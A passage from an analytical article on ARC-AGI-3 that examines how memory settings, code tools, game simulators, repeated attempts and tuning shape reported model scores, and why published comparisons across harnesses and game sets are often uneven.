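The most likely explanation is that both replay human moves but use different recordings. On any level the fastest player is at or below the baseline, so a harness that combines the fastest recording of each level would score 100%. One that replays a single person's whole game would lose points wherever that person was slow. A score in the mid-nineties would fit the second design and is close to the 95.4 that Bedi gives as the human baseline for the public games. This is a guess, so it is safer to cite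 them as two separate results.

ARC Prize's rules for community submissions exclude "human-derived answer keys" and lookup tables of solutions. The replay harness would break these rules by design.

### The missing experiment

It is unclear how much wording alone can add, because nobody appears to have published a test on ARC-AGI-3 that keeps the model, memory and tools fixed and changes only the facts about the games in the prompt, or only the display. Symbolica's comparison changed the prompts, tools, number of agents and reasoning setting together. Karten asks which component of the Continual Harness contributes most, but that question is still open.

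ARC Prize's own early tests have the same limitation. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness, in which the model writes and runs Python. On BP35 it scored 0.0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that the format in which models receive the games doesn't limit their performance, since the right handcrafted strategy can succeed with that format. The TR87 result does show that the raw grid contains enough information to win that game, but not that models read the grid well unaided, because a model with Python can have a program find the objects and compare the frames. The format could still have contributed to the 0.0% score on TR87 without a harness.

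The experiment would be simple to design but expensive to run, because scores vary between runs. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished harness ten times on the same twenty games and found a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If other harnesses vary as much, the scores from a single run with each of two prompts would have to differ by about 11 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. Measuring the effect of a prompt to within three points would take roughly 14 runs with each prompt. Symbolica paid $1,005 for one pass through the public games, and at that price the 28 runs would cost about $28,000 to test one change of wording on one model.

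## How memory settings change a score

There are two fairly clean comparisons of memory settings on ARC-AGI-3, though nobody has isolated the effect of a prompt's wording. In July 2026 OpenAI ran one model on the public games with and without two memory settings, and the score was 25 points higher with them. In September ARC Prize ran another model on the withheld games with two harnesses that handle memory differently, and the scores differed by 36 to 80 points.

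### What the original harness threw away

A language model remembers nothing between calls. Each time the software asks it for a move, it has only its training and the text now in its context window. The original official harness assembled that text in a loop:

1. The software adds the latest frame to the record of the game and sends the record to the model.
2. The model reasons in private. In FT09, the tile-matching game, it might suspect that a patterned tile is a clue and plan four clicks to test the idea.
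3. The model replies with an action and, if it chooses, a comment.
4. The software makes the move and adds the reply to the record. It discards the private reasoning, and the plan for the other three clicks goes with it.
5. If the record is now longer than 175,000 characters, the software deletes the oldest messages.

ARC Prize's test software documentation, *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, specifies exactly one action per structured reply. A plan of four clicks therefore takes four replies, and the model has to reconstruct the plan from the board and its own comments before each of the last three. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had "to figure out the game anew" for each action.

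Sol could have worked around this by writing its plans in its replies. It was told in the launch prompt that the whole reply would carry over, but OpenAI found only brief notes there. This is probably because Sol was trained with its earlier reasoning in view, so it had little need to copy plans into its replies.

Step 5 is rolling truncation. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, where c(sₜ) is the part of the record sₜ that reaches the model, it amounts to

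c(sₜ) = the last 175,000 characters of sₜ, rounded to whole messages

The number of turns this covers depends on how the software writes out a frame, which neither OpenAI's post nor ARC Prize's documentation page shows. For a full frame of 64 by 64 cells, the number varies considerably between plausible formats.

| Format | Characters per frame | Frames that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One symbol per cell, with line breaks | 4,160 | 42 |
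| One symbol and a space per cell | 8,192 | 21 |
| Decimal numbers separated by a comma and a space | at least 12,288 | at most 14 |

Even 42 is too high, because the model's replies take up space and some actions return several frames. Games can also run much longer. ARC Prize quotes a note that GPT-6 Astra wrote at frame 708 of the game WA30, when a 42-frame window would reach back only to frame 667.

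The scoring formula heavily penalizes this kind of forgetting. In a six-level game, the last three levels carry 15 of the 21 units of weight. They also build on rules from earlier levels, and those rules may have dropped out of the window. A model can rediscover a rule by experimenting, but the extra actions count against its score, and RHAE squares the ratio. If it uses too many, it reaches the limit of five times the human baseline and the run ends.

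### Retained reasoning and compaction

Retaining the model's reasoning changes step 4. In OpenAI's current interface for developers, the Responses API, the tester's software can include the previous response's identifier in each new request. OpenAI then adds the model's earlier reasoning to its context. In the FT09 example, the context for the second click still includes the four-click plan and the hypothesis that led to it.

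Keeping the reasoning leaves less room for everything else, so the history reaches its limit sooner. Compaction changes what happens then. The provider's system replaces the older history with a shorter version, and the model continues from there. If m₁ to mₜ are the messages so far and compaction has covered the first k of them, the model receives

c(sₜ) = summary(m₁, …, mₖ), followed by mₖ₊₁, …, mₜ

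Rolling truncation drops messages only because they are old, while compaction can keep a rule the model learned on move 10 and drop thirty later frames in which nothing happened. But a compaction summary can also leave out a detail that matters three levels later, or record a wrong guess as fact.

Once the context window fills, rolling truncation keeps it nearly full for the rest of the game, whereas compaction clears most of it at intervals. OpenAI notes that a fuller window can slightly impair a model's performance, so truncation may lower performance a little even when it deletes only useless frames.

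### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's models scored so poorly on ARC-AGI-3 that the company suspected the test set-up. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 on the Semi-Private set and covered 160 replays and reasoning traces from both models. OpenAI says that analysis prompted it to examine Sol, which had scored 7.8%. Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics, but in the benchmark's small puzzles it dwelt on each action and made little progress.

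OpenAI rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 harness on the Responses API and turned on both settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes, including its private reasoning). The drop in output fits OpenAI's account of the problem, because a model that can read its earlier conclusions doesn't need to work them out again before every move. OpenAI also saw Sol spend less time thinking per action and follow more coherent strategies.

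For its demonstration video, OpenAI chose a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first of six levels. Sol completed all six with the new settings. A player who completes only the first level can score at most 4.8%, so going from there to a perfect score would add 3.8 points to the average over 25 games. Seven such improvements would more than account for the entire rise of 25 points. The average could therefore have tripled because Sol went from scoring almost nothing to completing the game in a handful of cases, with little change in the others. ARC Prize later described a similar all-or-nothing pattern in frontier models, which play at roughly human efficiency once they understand a game's mechanics.

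Chance probably doesn't explain the 25-point gain. OpenAI doesn't state how many runs it used for each score, but Lehmann and Vahdati measured a standard deviation of only about 4 points for a different harness.

It is harder to tell which setting changed the score, because a full experiment would have four conditions and OpenAI gives scores for only two.

| | Rolling truncation | Compaction |
|---|---|---|
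| Reasoning discarded | 13.3% | not reported |
| Reasoning retained | not reported | 38.3% |

OpenAI describes improvements after each step, so both settings probably helped, but their effects may not simply add up. Compaction should help more when the model retains its reasoning, because there is then more text to fit in and more worth saving. The part of the gain that comes from combining the settings is 38.3 − R − C + 13.3, where R is the score with retained reasoning alone and C is the score with compaction alone. Both of those scores are missing, so this part of the gain can't be calculated.

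The rebuilt harness also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the two limits similar because most of the text is grids, and its tokenizer turns each grid character into about one token. That is reasonable for the grids, but English prose runs to roughly four characters per token, so the new limit leaves more room for the written reasoning that the first setting preserves. This is probably a minor factor compared with the other two.

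The experiment tested only one model, on the easier public games, so it doesn't show that another provider's model would gain as much.

### Why 38.3% does not beat 30.2%

Five days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set the official record with 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two scores, but Sol played the 25 public games and Opus 5 played the Semi-Private ones. Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while Opus 5 ran only at "High" because the testing window was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

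The difference in games could reverse the order. If the new settings multiplied Sol's Semi-Private score of 7.8% by the same factor as its public score, Sol would score about 22%, well below Opus 5. This projection is rough because the factor may not carry over. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as the harder set, which contradicts its technical report. Sol's official scores agree with the technical report, since they were higher on the public games.

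The official harness may also have treated the two companies differently. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models, one without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the official comparison of 30.2% with 7.8% was also uneven, this time in Anthropic's favour. A fair comparison would run both models on the same withheld games and let each retain its reasoning.

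### Chollet's reply

In his reply to OpenAI, quoted by The Decoder, Chollet rejects harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format", but accepts general-purpose API settings if their developers did not make them for ARC-AGI-3 and they are "available to all API users". Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions, since OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

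He added that ARC Prize had been through "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" over how best to test the company's models, particularly with compaction, and he welcomed OpenAI "starting to figure out the answer". He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

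The Decoder took Chollet's reply as an admission that ARC Prize's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. This slightly overstates the quoted words, which accept the new settings without calling the old result unfair. ARC Prize's response to OpenAI defended the official scores as a standardised approach that leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

Chollet's rule is a sensible way to keep out knowledge of the games, but reporting the settings doesn't solve the parity problem. Suppose one company's compaction preserves the rules of a game well and another's loses them. Their scores could differ even if the models learn the rules equally well. A reader who knows that both used compaction still can't tell how much of the gap comes from the summaries. Reporting the cost helps with a different worry, that one provider is getting a higher score by using more computation.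 OpenAI's post gives the ratio of output tokens but no cost in dollars.

### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize followed up in September by testing GPT-6 Astra in two official conditions. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's system to preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies. These are the Semi-Private scores and the cost of each run.

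| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores in their columns, but they come from different effort settings. When both scores use the same setting, the adapter's gain is smallest at "max" and largest at "low". ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little, but the gains between columns are far too large to be noise.

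The adapter cost less in every row, by between 34% and 60%. ARC Prize also compared the two harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that both had solved, including public games. On these, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total and was about 3.66 times faster by total elapsed time. The token saving was measured on a sample that favours the Standard harness, since it leaves out every game in which the Standard run failed.

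Within each column, runs at higher effort mostly cost less, even though more reasoning means more output. This is probably because a model that reasons more needs fewer moves, and every move requires sending it the accumulated text again.

With the adapter, Astra at "max" used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. RHAE barely reflects a lead of this size because it caps level scores.

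The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% sets Astra with the adapter against Sol with the Standard harness. Switching from Sol to Astra on the Standard harness adds 54.9 points, and then switching to the adapter adds 37.2. The split would probably differ if the harness changed first, but ARC Prize lists no adapter score for Sol. If Sol reached about 22% with the adapter, as in the rough projection above, the harness would account for about 15 points and the model for about 77. The newer model accounts for most of the gap in both calculations.

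### Does the adapter add ability, or did the Standard harness withhold it?

ARC Prize uses its two harnesses to answer separate questions, and it defends the Standard one by arguing that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. This argument has some merit, because deciding what to write down is part of learning a long task, and a system that takes poor notes has a real weakness. The adapter takes over some of that work, since compaction involves judging what to keep from a long history. If OpenAI's system relies on a separate, well-tuned summarizer for that, some of the credit for Astra's score belongs to the summarizer.

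The adapter also gives Astra better recall than a person has. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad and relied on memory, while a model can consult an exact record of its earlier frames and reasoning until compaction replaces it.

But those testers could remember their plans and thoughts from one move to the next, and retained reasoning gives a model something similar. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness, even though the Standard harness is simpler software.

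Runs with the adapter also used about half as many tokens as the Standard runs on the games that both harnesses solved. If the adapter were doing a lot of extra thinking on Astra's behalf, they should have used more. The lower token use is what one would expect if much of the work in the Standard runs went into recovering conclusions that Astra had already reached.

Astra's scores varied by 45 points across reasoning-effort settings with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 points with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, TNW's article on the mixed comparison, points out that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at "max" in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter scores are near 100%, so they can't show how much extra reasoning would help on harder games. Still, Astra evidently didn't need much reasoning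 per move on these games as long as it could build on what came before.

The "none" row also complicates the usual explanation of the gain. The name suggests that this setting switches off private reasoning, which would leave the adapter almost none to retain, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that rise presumably comes from the earlier frames, moves and visible replies that the adapter keeps or summarizes. For Astra, losing this record of the game may therefore have mattered at least as much as losing the private reasoning.

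Oddly, Astra also scored higher with the Standard harness at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Without private reasoning, Astra may work things out in its visible reply, where it can keep them as notes, while at "low" it does the same work in private and loses it. If so, the Standard harness can lower a model's score because it reasons in private instead of in its reply. Rerunning "low" with an instruction to write out all conclusions would be a simple way to check.

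The evidence suggests that the Standard harness kept Astra from using ability it already had. Neither adapter feature reveals what a marker does or what the goal is, so Astra had to learn those things by playing. The Standard score is better read as a measure of how well a model learns when it has to rely on its own notes. Memory alone doesn't explain Astra's near-perfect result, though, because Sol had both settings in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3% on the easier games.

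The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, but it is not fully neutral between companies. A model whose training relied on retained reasoning loses more under this harness than a model that learned to write everything down. A ranking by Standard scores therefore reflects how closely each model's training matched the harness, as well as how well the model learns games.

### Later models

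Memory settings still mattered for the strongest models at the end of 2026. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by release, shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. According to Hamza Faisal's article for the news site Paktechstan on ARC Prize's 4 December announcement, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a provider adapter, so it scored lower with the Standard harness.

For most other models, the list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per release and doesn't name the harness, so it's unclear whether they had help with memory. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has 96.37%. All three scores are in or just below the range that Astra reached with the adapter, and far above what it scored without it. These models probably had help with memory too, though a model that takes better notes than Astra could in principle score as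 high without it. Middling scores are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% would be a record-level result for September with the Standard harness, but a mediocre one with an adapter.

The list's 99.95% for GPT-6 must be the adapter result, since Astra's best Standard score was 62.7%. The same column has 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, both from before ARC Prize introduced the Provider Adapter. The column therefore mixes scores from different setups, and anyone who uses it to judge how fast models have improved will repeat the mistake the press made in September.

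## Code tools and game simulators added to the model

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI's software kept its reasoning and summarised older history. It scored 100% with a harness that also let it write and run programs. In most of the strongest harnesses, the model writes a simulator of the game, known as an executable world model, and tests plans in it before acting in the game itself.

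### From a log to a plan

The fullest version of this method has six steps:

1. The software logs everything. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, describe a harness from Duke University that adds an entry to a text file after every action. The entry contains the action, the resulting board, the level, the score and the model's summary of its plan. The software never shortens this file, which can exceed 320,000 lines.
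2. The model searches the log with code. It doesn't have to read the whole file, because it can run a text search for every action that changed the score, or a short Python script that compares the boards before and after each click.
3. The model writes a program that predicts the game. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, require four functions. One builds a level's starting state from its first frame, one updates the state after an action, one draws the frame the player should then see, and one classifies the state as ongoing, won or lost.
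4. The software tests the program against the log. It runs the recorded actions through the program and lists every case in which the predicted frame differs from the real one. The model uses that list to correct the program.
5. The model plans inside the program. It can use breadth-first search, for example, which tries every single move, then every pair of moves and so on until one sequence ends in a simulated win.
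6. The software spends real actions. Schema makes the planned moves one at a time and cancels the rest as soon as a frame differs from the prediction. The model then goes back to step 3 with the new evidence.

Zeng and colleagues write the program as a function P:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is the current frame, aₜ the action, ôₜ₊₁ the predicted next frame and zₜ whatever the program has to remember. The program passes the test in step 4 if its prediction matches the real frame at every recorded step, but it can still be wrong about a situation that hasn't come up yet.

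The program needs the memory z because a frame doesn't always show everything that matters. In TU93, a bar of 64 cells shrinks as the player uses up a limited number of moves. After one move the bar has 63 cells, which fits any limit from 43 to 127 moves. After the second it has 61, which narrows the limit to between 43 and 51. The true limit is 50. A program that looked only at the current frame would have no move count to compare with the bar.

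### Astra's tools in TU93

GPT-6 Astra took most of these steps when ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, which doesn't require a simulator. In the maze game TU93, it used separate programs to model routes, combat and patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions.

ARC Prize gives no action counts for that run, but Lehmann and colleagues describe similar programs in the same game in more detail. On one late level, Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the 4,096-cell frame to a map of 9 by 13 rooms that also recorded the hazards and the direction the player was facing. It left the move bar out of its predictions. A search through 189 positions found a 13-move route that removed a hazard on the way to the goal, and Claude followed it to the end of the level.

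GPT-5.6 Sol had to correct its simulator on another level. The simulator had matched every earlier frame, and it predicted that the player could safely enter a patrol's cell because the patrol would move away. The move was safe, but the patrol was destroyed instead, which revealed a missing rule that touching a patrol from the side destroys it. After Sol's helper agent added the rule, the simulator reproduced all 168 recorded moves in the test, and a search of 33 positions found a 12-move route to the exit.

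### Why the scoring formula favours simulators

RHAE counts only the moves that the game registers, not tool calls. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that makes roughly ten tool calls per turn to search the log, write and fix a parser, and settle on a plan.

Even a failed search can save actions. In KA59, Sol's program searched all 6,888 positions it could reach on one level and found no way to win, so one of its rules had to be wrong. The program had treated every piston as extending downward. Sol revised the rule so that pistons extend away from the surface they are fixed to, confirmed it with moves that were already part of its new plan, and finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

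Squaring the ratio makes good planning more valuable. On one LS20 level, Zeng and colleagues' agent needed 65 actions with its planning tools and 233 without them, even though the simulator in the version without planning passed all 252 checks at the start of the level. Before the cap is applied, the level score is almost 13 times as high with the planning tools as without them.

### The main systems

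ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists most of these systems but doesn't name the models they use. The model names below come from the builders' own reports and from Lehmann and colleagues, who compared many of the systems.

| System | How it plays | Model | Public games | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | General agent with memory and code tools | Opus 4.7 | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| Read-Grep-Bash | Searches the game log with text tools and Python | not named | 50.2% | none listed |
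| PRO-LONG | Developed version of the same idea | Fable 5 | 94.6% | $1,500 |
| baseline1 | Builds and tests a simulator, then plans in it | GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | $400 |
| Schema | Simulator, history test, search and checks on each move | Fable 5 | 99.2% | none found |
| Retrodict | Has to explain the recorded history before acting | not named | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | Optional simulator, built by a helper agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | $4,880 |
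| Tycho | Same | Opus 5 | 100% | $2,986 |
| AVO | Plays directly, with lasting memory and a supervisor | Opus 5 | 100% | none given |

Read-Grep-Bash comes from the same four Duke researchers as PRO-LONG. Read-Grep-Bash probably used Opus 4.6, the model ARC Prize used in its own early tests of the Duke harness. Tycho reached 100% with two models, and its cost on the leaderboard matches that of its Opus 5 run.

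The costs are not comparable. The leaderboard lists $400 for Sergey Rodionov's baseline1, but Lehmann and colleagues estimate that his runs with Sol would cost $2,700 to $3,100 at list prices. Even that estimate assumes the unusually cheap reuse of earlier text that he got through a subscription. In his own preliminary tests with ordinary paid access, the cost appeared to be about five times as high. Lehmann and colleagues built a competing system, but they based their estimate on token counts that Rodionov had released.

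### Which parts raise the score

Fox and colleagues tested the log and the tools separately with GPT-5.5, allowing at most 500 actions per game. With the log but only a tool for reading files, the model scored 23.1%. Text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2%. With all the tools but no log, it scored 24.0%. The log and code therefore helped much more together, when the model could use code to search the full log, than either did alone.

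The Duke prompt is about 30 lines long and doesn't ask for a simulator, but the models sometimes wrote one. In M0R0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 programmed the game's rules and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema with Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the highest human action counts, removing one part of Schema at a time.

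| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No test against the history | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| No check after each move | 52.4% |

The largest drop came from removing the simplest part, the check of each new frame against the prediction. Without it, the agent kept following plans that had already gone wrong, and 58% of its actions came after the first mismatch in a plan. The smaller drops are less certain. Lehmann and Vahdati measured a standard deviation of about 4 points over twenty games, which would be nearly 6 points over ten. If each score in the table comes from a single run with similar variation, two versions would have to differ by about 16 points to rule out chance. Only the version without checks differs from the complete one by that much.

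A more accurate simulator doesn't always lead to a higher score. Lehmann and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on all 25 public games in four versions of Tycho. It scored 79.1% without a simulator, 85.4% when it maintained one itself and 88.5% when it could ask a helper agent to build one. In the fourth version, the software called the helper automatically whenever the simulator failed a test. The resulting simulators predicted 88.1% of the tested moves correctly, compared with 16.2% when the model chose when to call the helper, but the score was lower, at 83.1%.

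A simulator can reproduce every movement in a game without containing the goal. In SK48, Opus 4.8 and its helper built an accurate simulator of a gripper and blocks before they had seen a win. They guessed at the winning arrangement from pictures at the edge of the board and used the simulator to find ways to reach each guess. The agent took 314 actions in that game without completing a level.

Most of Tycho's gain didn't depend on a simulator. Opus 4.8 scores 4.8% on the public games with ARC Prize's minimal harness. Tycho's version without a simulator, which still had the full record, Python and file storage, raised that by about 74 points. The best version with a simulator added only another 9. The reasoning settings differed, so the 74 points don't precisely measure the effect of those tools. AVO's result also suggests that a simulator is optional, because NVIDIA deliberately left out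 a layer for building one and still reached 100%.

Newer models need the simulator even less. Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with four models available in November 2026, three times per version, and every average score was at least 98.68%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% both without a simulator and with automatic repair. Repair reduced its average total actions from 7,014 to 6,277 but raised the cost from $49 to $335, or about 39 cents for each action saved. The two Claude models hardly used the simulator unless the software triggered repairs. RHAE on the public games can no longer show whether a simulator helps these models, though it might still help on harder games.

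### Why OpenClaw scored 5.2%

OpenClaw had memory and could run code, yet it scored far below the other systems. ARC Prize adapted it for the benchmark and submitted the result itself. The leaderboard doesn't list the model, but Karten identifies it as Claude Opus 4.7, as do Lehmann and colleagues.

Opus 4.7 was weak at these games without help, scoring 0.18% on the Semi-Private set in ARC Prize's own test, but that can't fully explain OpenClaw's low score. The older Opus 4.6 did little better in official testing, at 0.50%, yet reached 42.4% on the public games in PRO-LONG. Fox and colleagues' figures also imply that Opus 4.6 scored between 21% and 27% in an ordinary coding agent without the log, which is higher than OpenClaw's score.

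Karten blames the way OpenClaw stored what it learned, which he says was mostly as text and not as programs it could run again. This is plausible, but his team built a rival harness and didn't test the explanation on OpenClaw.

His team did test another general agent, Hermes, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model its own harness used. Hermes completed 70 levels and the team's harness completed 64, but Hermes scored 8.25% and the harness scored 20.54%. Hermes used 15.3 times as many actions as humans on the levels it completed, and a level finished with that many actions scores about 0.4%. It ran code constantly but almost never saved a program for later use.

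OpenClaw probably didn't get far in most games, which is a more basic problem than wasting actions. Lehmann and colleagues ranked each system's games against recorded human plays, first by levels completed and only then by actions. OpenClaw ranked above about 16% of the human plays, while Tycho with Opus 4.8 ranked above about 86%. ARC Prize hasn't published an explanation, so it's unclear how much of OpenClaw's result was due to the model and how much to the way OpenClaw used its tools.

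### One model on the public games

GPT-5.6 Sol provides the cleanest comparison across harnesses, because several teams ran it on the same 25 games at its maximum reasoning setting.

| Harness | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original official harness | – | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's rebuilt version | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Files, a command line and code | 62.3% |
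| Schema | Simulator, history test, planning and checked moves | 96.7% |
| Tycho | A different simulator harness with a helper agent | 100% |

The 34-point gain from Codex to Schema is the most reliable evidence that a simulator harness can raise scores beyond what general code tools achieve, because Zeng and colleagues ran both. Sol won 15 games in Codex and all 25 in Schema. The 24-point gain from OpenAI's rebuilt harness to Codex is less certain because different teams ran the two tests, and their prompts and action limits may have differed. The last gain, from 96.7% to 100%, is small enough to be due to chance.

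Sol discovered the game rules itself in Schema and Tycho, but people designed the method for organising its discoveries, including the history test, the planning tools and the instructions for using them. The scores with these two harnesses therefore also reflect how well those people understood the kind of problem Sol would face.

### "From 30% to 100%"

NVIDIA claims in the headline section of its post on AVO that the system raised Claude Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 30% is Opus 5's official ARC Prize score of 30.16% on the Semi-Private games at its High reasoning setting. The 100% comes from the public games at a different reasoning setting. Later in the post, NVIDIA acknowledges the differences in setup and warns against using the two figures to measure AVO's contribution.

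Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes the same comparison without that warning. Its agent, which also used Opus 5, followed PRO-LONG's method and wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. The post presents the gap between 99.95% and 30.16% as intelligence that goes unused without a harness.

A proper comparison needs Opus 5's score on the public games in the official harness, but ARC Prize lists only which of those games it finished. Other models scored higher on the public games than on the Semi-Private ones, which suggests that the missing score is above 30%. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.8% and 1.5%. Opus 5 would score about 35% on the public games if its score rose by a similar number of points, or about 51% if it rose by the same ratio as Sol's. The harnesses would then have added roughly 50 to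 65 points instead of 70. These estimates are rough, but the gain is probably still large.

### Repeated attempts and tuning

ARC Prize warns that it can't verify the self-reported scores on its community leaderboard. Lehmann and colleagues replayed their agents' moves through the official service. The replay confirms that the moves earn the reported score, but it doesn't show how the agents found them.

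Repeated attempts can also raise a score without improving the agent. If an agent has an even chance of scoring 0% or 100% on a game, it averages 50% on one attempt, but the better of two attempts averages 75%. In PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% per run and 60.1% when Fox and colleagues kept the best of five runs for each game. An earlier release of Schema ran Opus 4.8 first, reran every game below 80% with the stronger Fable 5, and kept the better result. Its 98.98% therefore combined the results of two models, although Schema later reached 99.2% with Fable 5 alone. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* discloses an even larger advantage: its 100% runs reused what the agent had learned in earlier runs.

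Most of the builders also had the scored games available while they worked. Lehmann and colleagues set aside five public games for developing Tycho but included them in the final score. They also compared the four versions on all 25 games and reported the best one's score of 100% on those same games. A team that does no such tuning itself can still inherit it by borrowing from another team's harness. *Kepler* (2026) describes a harness that takes mechanisms from Retrodict and Tycho. NVIDIA based parts of AVO's game interface on VISTA, another harness that had completed every public level.

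### The builders' reply

The builders argue that testing a model without tools is unrealistic. Strands Agents describes its set-up as the "minimal harness that developers ship to production every day", and NVIDIA writes that "the model is not the entire agent". Companies that deploy agents usually give them files, code and some memory, so a score with those tools is more useful to someone choosing such an agent than a score without them.

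Strands Agents overstates how ordinary its set-up was. The framework is a general product, but the published code connects it to a program that draws the game's boards as text, keeps the log and reads the agent's moves from a file. The code also uses tools modelled on PRO-LONG's. None of this contains the rules of a game, but developers don't ship that combination to customers.

Tools can also make a test too easy to distinguish between models. With tools, any of the four newest models in Lehmann and colleagues' study would score nearly perfectly on the public games. But the test without tools was too hard to distinguish between the four leading models at launch, when they all scored 0.5% or less.

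The argument from deployment is weaker for simulators than for code tools in general, because ARC-AGI-3 is unusually easy to simulate. Nothing changes while the model thinks, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and every cell has an exact colour. A short program can therefore reproduce a game perfectly and test a long plan without using any actions. An agent that handles customer requests or uses unreliable websites rarely works under those conditions, so a simulator may improve its results much less than it improves these scores.

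## Do harness gains carry over to unseen games?

The custom harness scores close to 100% are on the 25 public games, which the builders could study as they worked. These harnesses may score well because they give the model something useful in any unfamiliar game, such as a searchable record of its moves, or because their builders kept adjusting them to do well on these particular games. Scores on the same 25 games can't distinguish between these explanations.

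A transfer test can. The builders work on some games, called development games, and then someone scores the harness on held-out games, which played no part in building or tuning it. Comparing the two final scores isn't enough, because one group of games may simply be harder. The useful comparison is between the two gains. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between them the harness adaptation gap:

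G = (D₁ − D₀) − (T₁ − T₀)

D is the average score on the development games and T is the average on the held-out games, with 0 and 1 marking scores before and after the change to the harness. Suppose tuning the harness raises D from 20% to 60% and T from 10% to 30%. The gains are 40 and 20 points, so the gap between them is 20 points and half of the improvement carried over. If all of it had carried over, the gap would be zero.

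A small gap between results on development games and unseen games is weak evidence that a harness's gains carry over when its development score is already near the maximum. A harness that scores 95% on its development games can gain only 5 more points on them. A game also stops being held out once anyone uses its score to choose between versions of the harness.

### ARC Prize's trial before launch

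Before launch, ARC Prize tested whether harness gains carry over by taking the harnesses its hired researchers had built around LS20, FT09 and VC33 and running them on the full public set. The Duke harness solved all three original games in about as many actions as people need.

The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives only two results for the other 22 games, both with Claude Opus 4.6. The Duke harness raised the score on a variant of TR87 from 0.0% to 97.1%, but the score on BP35 was 0.0% with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards general intelligence because their "performance on seen environments does not translate to unseen environments".

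With the harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on BP35, an unfamiliar game. It had also scored 0.0% on BP35 without a harness, so the result doesn't show a drop in score, although people often describe it that way.

According to ARC Prize, the researchers had only LS20, FT09 and VC33 to work with, so TR87 and BP35 were both unseen. The harness that scored 97.1% on TR87 therefore worked almost perfectly on a new game, which contradicts ARC Prize's conclusion as worded. The two results do support the weaker claim that a harness built on three games can greatly raise the score on one new game and have no effect on another.

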